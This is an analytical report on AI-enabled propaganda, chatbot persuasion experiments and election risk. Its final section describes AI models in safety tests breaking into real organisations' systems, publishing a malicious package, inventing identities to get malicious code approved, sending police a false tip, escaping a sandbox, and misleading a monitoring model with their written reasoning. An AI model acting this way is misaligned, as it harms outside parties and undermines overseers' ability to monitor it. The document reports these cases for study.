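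However, a covert campaign can deceive people without making false claims. The Chinese posts about data centres linked to legitimate news stories on electricity prices, but the people behind them posed as ordinary Americans. Checking the claims against their sources would not detect that.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) is more reassuring. Google saw people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use its models to produce political material, but had not found that material in circulation or seen a breakthrough in what such campaigns can do. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, matched generated text word for word to published posts. Google's users may have published less, or its investigators may have traced less of what they published.

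### When the model refuses

Some users changed their plans after a refusal but did not abandon them. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants in material meant to provoke the security forces to act against them, and the user switched to anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified an invented dossier as political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording.

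The clearest case began in October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was plainly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on memes and videos across several platforms. No video had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108.

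The user described this as part of a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 staff in one province alone. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called it "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). By the user's own count, one unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments.

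Low view counts are weaker evidence that a campaign did little harm when it targets only a few people. The same status reports describe a fake obituary for one dissident and thousands of false complaints meant to get another's account restricted. According to the reports, some targets stopped posting altogether, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Anthropic reports that people linked to an Iranian opposition group in exile used Claude to study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic put that campaign in category 2, but a contact inside Iran who confided in the impersonator could be harmed however small the audience was.

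### A propaganda site before and after AI

The company reports rarely compare a campaign's output with what the same people produced without AI. Morgan Wack and colleagues made that comparison in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study of DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

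This is better evidence of what AI adds than a list of seized accounts, because it has a baseline. But it covers only one site, and whoever ran the site may have changed other things at the same time, such as the budget or the choice of subjects.

### Changed instructions at Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

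On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology four days later, xAI blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including ones not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts by X users. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

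The May instruction specified a topic, while the July instructions covered how to respond and the content came from other users' posts. An operator can therefore cause this kind of output without asking for it, and perhaps without foreseeing it.

In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change. An answer written under that instruction could be grounded in every source it cited and still mislead, because the user would not know which sources Grok had left out.

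Outsiders noticed the May and July changes within hours because anyone on X could read Grok's replies. Most chatbots answer in private, where a subtler instruction could go unnoticed for much longer. The only explanations of who changed what come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue employee or old code.

### Pages that reach chatbots from outside

A chatbot may repeat propaganda even if it wasn't written for chatbots. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, runs sites that look like American local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Sadeghi reports that ten chatbots repeated its stories 31.75 per cent of the time in NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024. Several cited the fake newspapers as if they were real. One group of stories claimed that Ukrainian officials had spent Western aid on luxuries, including a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht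 called My Legacy.

Those stories had already reached senior American politicians, including JD Vance, then a senator, through social media and other ordinary channels. Sadeghi considers the chatbots' repetition of them an unintended consequence, whereas she believes the Pravda network deliberately tries to corrupt AI systems. The chatbots may have spread the yacht story further or made it seem more credible to people who checked it. They did much better on the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which news organisations had covered in many languages. All except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity.

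Intent is easiest to establish in commerce, where companies publish rankings that put their own products first. Marketers may sell political influence too. According to Anthropic, one person in Kenya used the same template for political tweets and for retail brands. The French agency behind the 70 fake news sites designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and it served different political sides in different countries. Since chatbots find pages through search, higher rankings could also bring the articles into their answers.

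The International Burke Institute's website also has features that could lead chatbots to cite it. It offered a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, along with a list of famous experts such as Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to those experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT tends to retrieve and cite pages that look like evidence, as an index surrounded by real academic articles does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports testing whether chatbots cite these sites, though asking the chatbots a few dozen questions would give a first answer.

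NewsGuard's audit before the 2026 midterm elections found that chatbots also cite partisan sites that pose as American local newspapers. This matters because many people now use chatbots to look things up. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them. But a citation doesn't prove that a site's owner was targeting chatbots, because the owners of such sites also want readers from search engines and social media. McQue also reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates, which can happen without anyone manipulating them.

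### What the companies can see

Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse. It doesn't say how many other influence campaigns it stopped, so the nine cases in eight months can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic also can't directly observe what happens to content after it leaves Claude, so it depends on public posts, other companies' data and outside researchers.

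The low audience figures may not apply to campaigns that nobody caught. Some of the people in these reports were careless. The Iranian users concealed themselves with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked, and the Bangladeshi program was named "fake_news_3.py". More careful people could reach larger audiences without being detected. Anthropic also kept the figures low by stopping several campaigns before they had time to build an audience.

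Other numbers come from the propagandists themselves. The Malaysian campaign's control panel recorded millions of views for one politician's account, some of them deliberately artificial, and Anthropic could not verify the count. Contractors with something to sell and officials reporting to superiors have good reason to inflate such numbers.

The companies also decide what to publish, and they have their own interests. OpenAI devoted its June report to two Chinese campaigns in the lowest category. One opposed data centres of the kind OpenAI depends on, and accounts connected to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The evidence looks sound, and OpenAI says it found no meaningful spread. But many Americans have their own objections to data centres, and a report on such a small campaign could make those objections look foreign.

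The largest gap in the evidence is campaigns run on downloaded models, because no company has a log of what those models write. The Chinese status reports mention experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it learned of the claim only because one official used ChatGPT for copy-editing. The anti-Takaichi posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its own models, and without that official's prompts it would have had little reason to connect them to the Chinese campaign.

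### Banning accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all respond to misuse by banning accounts. Bans work best while a campaign is still being prepared. They can also expose the rest of an operation. One account led Anthropic to all 70 of the French agency's sites, because the agency hosted them behind a single deployment. Companies can also warn one another, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan user, who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

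That user's case also shows that bans have limited effect, because banned users can come back or move to other services. The Bangladeshi campaign rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever ran it to try again. *Operation “Stop News”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2024 and had to ban again a year later, when it was also making videos with other companies' tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Chinese hacking groups using software that registers accounts automatically or pools many accounts on different AI services, so that losing one account barely disrupts their work. Google's report is about hackers, but propagandists could use the same software.

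A ban also leaves the published text in place. A chatbot that searches the web can still find the French agency's articles after Anthropic closes the account used to write them, unless the host or the search engine acts. Bans also could not have prevented the Grok episodes, because the changes came from inside the company, and they cannot stop someone from writing a false page by hand.

Still, some determined users have stayed with models that a provider can monitor. Both Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT through VPNs, although they could have downloaded capable Chinese models for free and run them unmonitored. OpenAI doesn't know why. If ChatGPT was better or more convenient for the work, losing access to it hindered the campaigns somewhat.

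Outsiders could help to determine whether bans reduce the amount of propaganda. Anthropic offers a full list of the French agency's sites and accounts, and the method Wack and colleagues applied to DCWeekly would work in reverse, by counting what the sites published before and after the ban. If output fell and stayed low, the ban probably did more than inconvenience the agency. If output soon recovered, the agency had presumably found another model.

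## Experiments on readers and evidence from elections

A false answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Randomised experiments can measure whether chatbots change people's opinions. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot that argues for a position and others to a neutral conversation or none, then compare the two groups' opinions. View counts from real campaigns can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and audits grade chatbots' answers without testing them on readers.

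### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes the largest study of this kind. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

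The 9.4-point figure is an average across people, and it doesn't mean that 9.4 per cent of them changed sides. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 9.4 points, or if about one person in ten swung from total disagreement to total agreement and nobody else moved. Relative figures can also make an effect sound larger than it is. Telling the models to use facts and evidence in their arguments made them 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction did, but that was a rise from 8.3 points to 10.6.

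Opinions about famous candidates moved less. In a *Nature* study from the same month (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, reports that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was strongest among people who had opposed that candidate. For example, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

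The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions on the measure moved by more than ten points. Voters had presumably heard far less about it than about Trump, so a few minutes of argument made up a larger share of what they knew.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In a further experiment, which tested behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to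 Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

### Why the more persuasive models were less accurate

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 study, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 study, a model limited to messages as short and slow as a debater's made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

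Models that made more claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent (about seven) would be inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent (about one) of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

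The false claims may be a by-product of this approach rather than part of what makes it persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether adding false claims increases persuasion.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that listeners rarely notice when a persuader's claims are false. It found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

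A manipulator can use this method with a small model. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download. A second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

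Chatbots can also argue people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello and others, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. In *Don't panic yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) took this as a sign that models may persuade better when the evidence supports their claims.

Costello and colleagues tested that possibility in 2026. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

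| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, truth had no consistent advantage in these averages. GPT-4o was about equally effective at promoting the theory and arguing against it, and the newer models differed in which they did better. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions. Even when it was told to promote the theory, belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it.

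Debunking a theory had more effect than promoting it on two other measures. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it, an increase that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to believe.

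Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut its persuasive effect in favour of conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, because it could choose true facts and leave out the context. Someone who checked each of those claims against a source would find most of them supported and might still be misled.

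These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that made-up information added nothing to political persuasion. People on either side of an ordinary policy dispute can cite plenty of true facts, but someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether people think less of a chatbot that deceives them. In the first two of one paper's four experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But in a pooled analysis of all four, people gave higher ratings to the chatbots that argued against the theories.

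### How long the effects last

Both December 2025 studies contacted participants again a month later. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study, and about a third of the effect remained in the American one. In the 2024 conspiracy study, the reduction in belief was still present after two months.

The 2026 study had a longer follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that could be due to chance. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A 1.9-point shift is small, but it is hard to attribute to participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, since few would remember to do so ten months later.

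Immediate corrections worked well. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, some participants heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the model's specific false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

That correction was close to the best anyone could get, because it was immediate, named the deceiver and answered each falsehood. Someone misinformed by a chatbot at home may never find out. The researchers also couldn't measure how long an uncorrected belief would last, because it would have been unethical to leave participants deceived.

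### Why experiments overstate everyday influence

Participants in these studies agreed to take part, usually for money, and then focused on one argument for several minutes. Outside a study, they might have ignored the message, closed the window or heard the other side an hour later. The researchers also measured most effects immediately, before they could fade. Participants in the voter study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded than they would be in ordinary use.

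Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a survey. Their participants provided some evidence to the contrary by continuing for seven exchanges on average, when they could have stopped after two and still been paid.

Reaching people also costs money. A 2025 study by Chen and others, quoted by Simon and Altay, found that AI could be as persuasive per person as human persuaders when the audience had to listen, but that campaigns could still expand traditional methods much more easily. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Texting would let a chatbot reach people who never asked for its opinion, though they can still decline to answer.

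Another difference from everyday chatbot use, which could matter as much, is that the models in the experiments were arguing a case. A chatbot that repeats a planted story may do so in one sentence of an answer to a factual question. In the closest comparison, people only read a 200-word message written by a model, and their opinions moved by 6 to 7 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation. But that message was also written to persuade, so the result doesn't show how many people would believe, for example, a chatbot's passing statement that a Danish instructor died at Kryvyi Rih.

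### How many people get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report*. The share who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1 per cent called chatbots their main source of news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that weekly use was 17 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 and 5 per cent in the oldest group.

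If the 10 per cent who get news from chatbots each week all had one conversation like those in the 2026 study, with every chatbot arguing for the same side, average opinion across the whole population would initially move by about 1.3 points. About 0.2 points of that shift would remain after ten months. If only one in a hundred of those users had such a conversation, the initial shift would be about 0.01 points. This is a rough illustration, because it ignores repeated conversations and the people who hear about them second-hand.

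An outsider who publishes false pages could hardly cause the larger shift, since most users will never ask a question that leads the chatbot to those pages. A company that runs a popular chatbot could do so much more easily, because it already has the audience and writes the system prompt. Costello and colleagues warn that most models would probably comply if their designers instructed them to mislead. However, the quick discovery of the changes to Grok's instructions suggests that manipulation at that scale would be hard to keep secret.

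### Elections since 2024

Many commentators expected AI to disrupt the elections of 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's population had recently voted or would soon vote. Tech Policy Press' *The AI election panic* describes automated calls that reached up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters, in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting. But it also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results.

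Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion in their review of that year, finding that politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms mattered much more than AI. Campaigns also used AI less than expected. Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, reported that most campaign teams kept it to low-stakes work such as drafting emails and social media posts.

This is good evidence that no large effect occurred, but a small one would not be visible in election results. Nobody could separate a shift of a tenth of a percentage point from the other influences on the vote, and private conversations with chatbots leave no public trace. Chatbots were also weaker and less widely used in 2024 than they are now. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen, but caution that this success "should not be mistaken for stability".

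The American midterm elections of November 2026 are the obvious next test. Research published before the vote, such as NewsGuard's September audit, can show what people might have seen but not how it affected them. In *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that had just published a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. By then, millions of people were using chatbots both to look up election information and to create it. A month after the vote, it is too early to conclude that AI had no influence because there has been no scandal.

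### The argument that the fears are overblown

Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were all exaggerated. Simon and Altay developed the argument in 2025 with evidence from the intervening elections.

They argue that the supply of falsehoods has never been what limits how much misinformation people read. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, and each new item competes for the same finite attention. They cite a review by Budak and colleagues, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people who seek it out. Adding to the supply does not increase that fringe's demand. AI companies have found many propaganda campaigns with hardly any readers,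 which supports this part of the argument.

The quality of a fake matters less than it seems to, because crude fakes already work. Someone who wants to believe a story will accept an old photograph with a false caption. Other people judge a story largely by who published it, and AI can improve a video without improving its publisher's reputation. Simon and Altay point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an unknown account.

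They doubted that tailoring messages to people's personal data would add much, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested this. Giving a model information about the participant, or training it on such information, added only 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points.

All three arguments draw on a large body of research showing that the public is hard to persuade. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had zero average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. People are also reasonably good at telling true news from false. Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that when people err, they more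 often reject true news than accept false news.

Much of this evidence concerns adverts and news items, which cannot respond to a reader's objections as a chatbot can. This ability seems to account for more of a chatbot's influence than personal data does. In the 2025 study, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. People who can spot false news may not be as good at spotting false claims in conversation, which participants in the 2026 study seldom noticed. Costello and colleagues' results also suggest that models are not consistently worse at promoting falsehoods than at correcting them.

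The argument from demand also fits chatbots less well than it fits social media. People who follow a conspiracy page have usually chosen it, but a parent who asks a chatbot about a supplement wants a true answer and may get a planted falsehood. Simon and Altay reply that friends and colleagues make mistakes all the time and people cope. That may be right for most questions, though no experiment described here tested it with a chatbot's factual errors. Simon and Altay also concede that AI content could have a stronger effect in data voids, although they see no reason it would be more effective there than human-made falsehoods.

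Trust is the part of the sceptics' case most likely to change. They note that only 27 per cent of people in a 2024 survey trusted generative AI for political news, and that most people rely on a few familiar outlets. But the Reuters Institute found that by 2026 social media and video networks had overtaken television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way of getting news. Trust in news had fallen to 37 per cent, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. This does not refute the sceptics, since many people on social media still follow established outlets, but it means they can't assume that news habits will stay the same.

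### Coordinated AI personas

A different reply to the sceptics is that AI could produce the appearance of public agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that work towards a shared goal with little human oversight. Each account keeps a consistent identity and memory. The accounts vary what they post, adapt to people's reactions, and can work across several platforms.

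Earlier influence operations needed people to write the posts, or used software that repeated the same text, which made it easy to spot. A swarm could place accounts in many communities, each writing in the local style, so that a user sees apparently independent strangers agreeing. People treat such agreement as evidence, much as search models do when several apparently independent pages agree. If enough accounts agreed, no single account would need a reputation to be trusted.

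AI would not automatically help influence operations reach more people. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that in Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour, limits that AI could remove. But speed is of little use to accounts with no followers, as the uneven spread of Rybar's tweets suggests.

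Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they predict depend on how platforms recommend and moderate posts. They also expect people to spread a swarm's message further by sharing it. The mock posts in Costello and colleagues' experiment give some reason to doubt this, because people whom a model had persuaded of a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post in support of the theory. A swarm could still post messages itself, and it could harass journalists or dissidents into silence without persuading anyone.

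Experiments have tested how well one chatbot persuades one person, but their results don't show how thousands of coordinated accounts would affect a community. Researchers could test part of this safely on a simulated social network with volunteers, by varying how many AI accounts agree with a claim and whether participants know that the accounts are artificial. If belief in the claim rose with the number of accounts, fabricated consensus would be a more serious risk than the small audiences of known campaigns suggest. Propagandists' main obstacle so far has been attracting an audience on real platforms, and the experiment would not show whether coordinated AI accounts could overcome it.

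## How these risks differ from those of future systems

Even a swarm of fake accounts carries out a person's plan. Many researchers worry more about loss of control, in which AI systems would pursue their own aims against human wishes. This is the central case of future-system risk, meaning the harm people expect from AI more capable than today's. Studies of false answers have mostly left it out, as did Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy.

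In July 2026 the two subjects met. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests, after a prompt wrongly told them that they had no internet access. The incidents share features with both kinds of risk:

| | False answers that people exploit | Future-system risk, as usually described | The Claude incidents |
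|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aim leads to the harm | A propagandist's, a seller's or a hostile operator's | The AI system's own | The testers', who wanted a harmless exercise |
| What goes wrong in the model | It misjudges evidence, or produces a falsehood on request | It is highly competent, but its aims are wrong | It was competent at breaking in but misjudged where it was |
| Evidence | Audits, experiments and case reports | Arguments, forecasts and tests in artificial settings | Logs of real attacks, then experiments on the same models |
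| Size of the harm | Usually small for each person, but potentially spread over millions | Up to human extinction | A handful of organisations |
| Whether people can reverse it | They can correct the text, but not always what someone did after reading it | Possibly not at all | They can replace stolen passwords but not recall copied data |
| Main remedies | Better sources, abstention, warnings, account bans | Training in reliable aims, containment, slower development | Sealed test environments, further training, monitoring |

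Claims about present and future risks both rely on inference, but to different degrees. No superintelligent system has ever taken over, so the case for expecting a takeover depends on reasoning about what such systems would do. Present harms are easier to measure, but without data on how people use chatbots, any estimate of their total is also partly inferred.

Current and future risks differ more clearly in size and reversibility, though only in extreme cases. Current systems can also cause harm that can't be undone, as when a parent gives a child a dangerous supplement on a chatbot's advice. But in the worst future scenarios, nobody would be able to correct the mistake for everyone else.

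### Attacks that began in a safety test

The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Developers run these tests without the usual safeguards to learn what a model can do. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup, which Anthropic's partner Irregular had built, left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

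Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the system was not part of the exercise.

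In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the fictional network telling employees to install a software package that did not exist. The package's name was a kind of data void, because whoever registered it first would control what people found there. Mythos 5 registered it on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded malicious code. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter its live database.

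Early in the run, the model came close to recognising that the systems were real. It wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the systems were staged, partly because they gave the year as 2026 and it didn't recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, which were genuine. When security scanners later began installing the package, it treated them as participants in the exercise.

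In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Whether a false belief caused the attacks

Anthropic first said that the models had acted on a false belief, which would make the incidents mainly an operational failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) similarly describes a system that behaved as instructed "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence". But in September Anthropic withdrew much of its original explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

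Several experiments on Mythos 5 led to the change. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies rated 79 per cent of it as likely to come from real systems. But during the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45 per cent of the time. Only an explicit statement that the site was on the public internet made it abandon that route every time, and even then, in 22 per cent of cases, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

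The false belief mattered, since a clear enough correction stopped the upload. But it can't be the whole cause, because the model often continued after conceding that it might be wrong. Anthropic blames what it calls biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness. Momentum also seems to have contributed. When the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three more steps since.

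Similarly, one false article outweighed several true ones in Shah and Ozgur's simulated searches. In both cases, a false statement that appeared early had more influence than the evidence justified. Nobody has shown that the two failures have the same cause, and a model instructed to hack has stronger reasons to continue than one answering a question.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled another model. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, in which a Claude model reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the attack. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. The monitor had accepted an unsupported claim that everything was simulated, much as a chatbot might accept an unsupported claim from a web page planted to mislead it.

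### Deception that no user asked for

The UK AI Security Institute reported a related incident in August 2026. It had set several models a hacking challenge and deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to help get the code approved.

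Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Together, the two accounts imply that all the other models combined misbehaved in one of their 79 runs.

Propagandists and fraudsters have long invented people to win someone's trust, but here no propagandist had ordered the model to do it. The testers had not told the models to stay off the internet. The person the model tried to deceive was real, although according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the testers were unsure how far the model took the situation to be fictional.

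A much less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, caused a simpler incident on 18 July 2026, when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources (Bonifacic, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

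When a model gives a false answer in a chat window, the person who asked might check it. A model that can fill in forms may send a falsehood directly to an institution that has to take it seriously, even without a malicious user or superintelligence.

### Access and intelligence

In March 2023, Gary Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* distinguished the risk from superintelligent machines beyond human control from "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that the damage an AI can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which is often a matter of access. An unreliable model does little harm in a laboratory, but criminals can exploit it once it is widely known, and it can do more damage once companies connect it to other software and to people. He noted that one start-up had just raised $350 million to make such connections.

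Marcus thought that even with present systems, mass-produced propaganda combined with terrorism could conceivably lead to nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic, though he insisted that nobody knew how likely this was. He also took the longer-term danger seriously, describing language models as a dress rehearsal for technology that might be harder to control. He said that concern about present and future risks was "not an either/or situation".

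The incidents support his point about access. Once online, the Claude models got into companies' systems through weak passwords and unprotected pages, which did not take much intelligence. However, a capable model can also create its own access. Days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had reported that several of its models escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw that a mediocre model could not have found.

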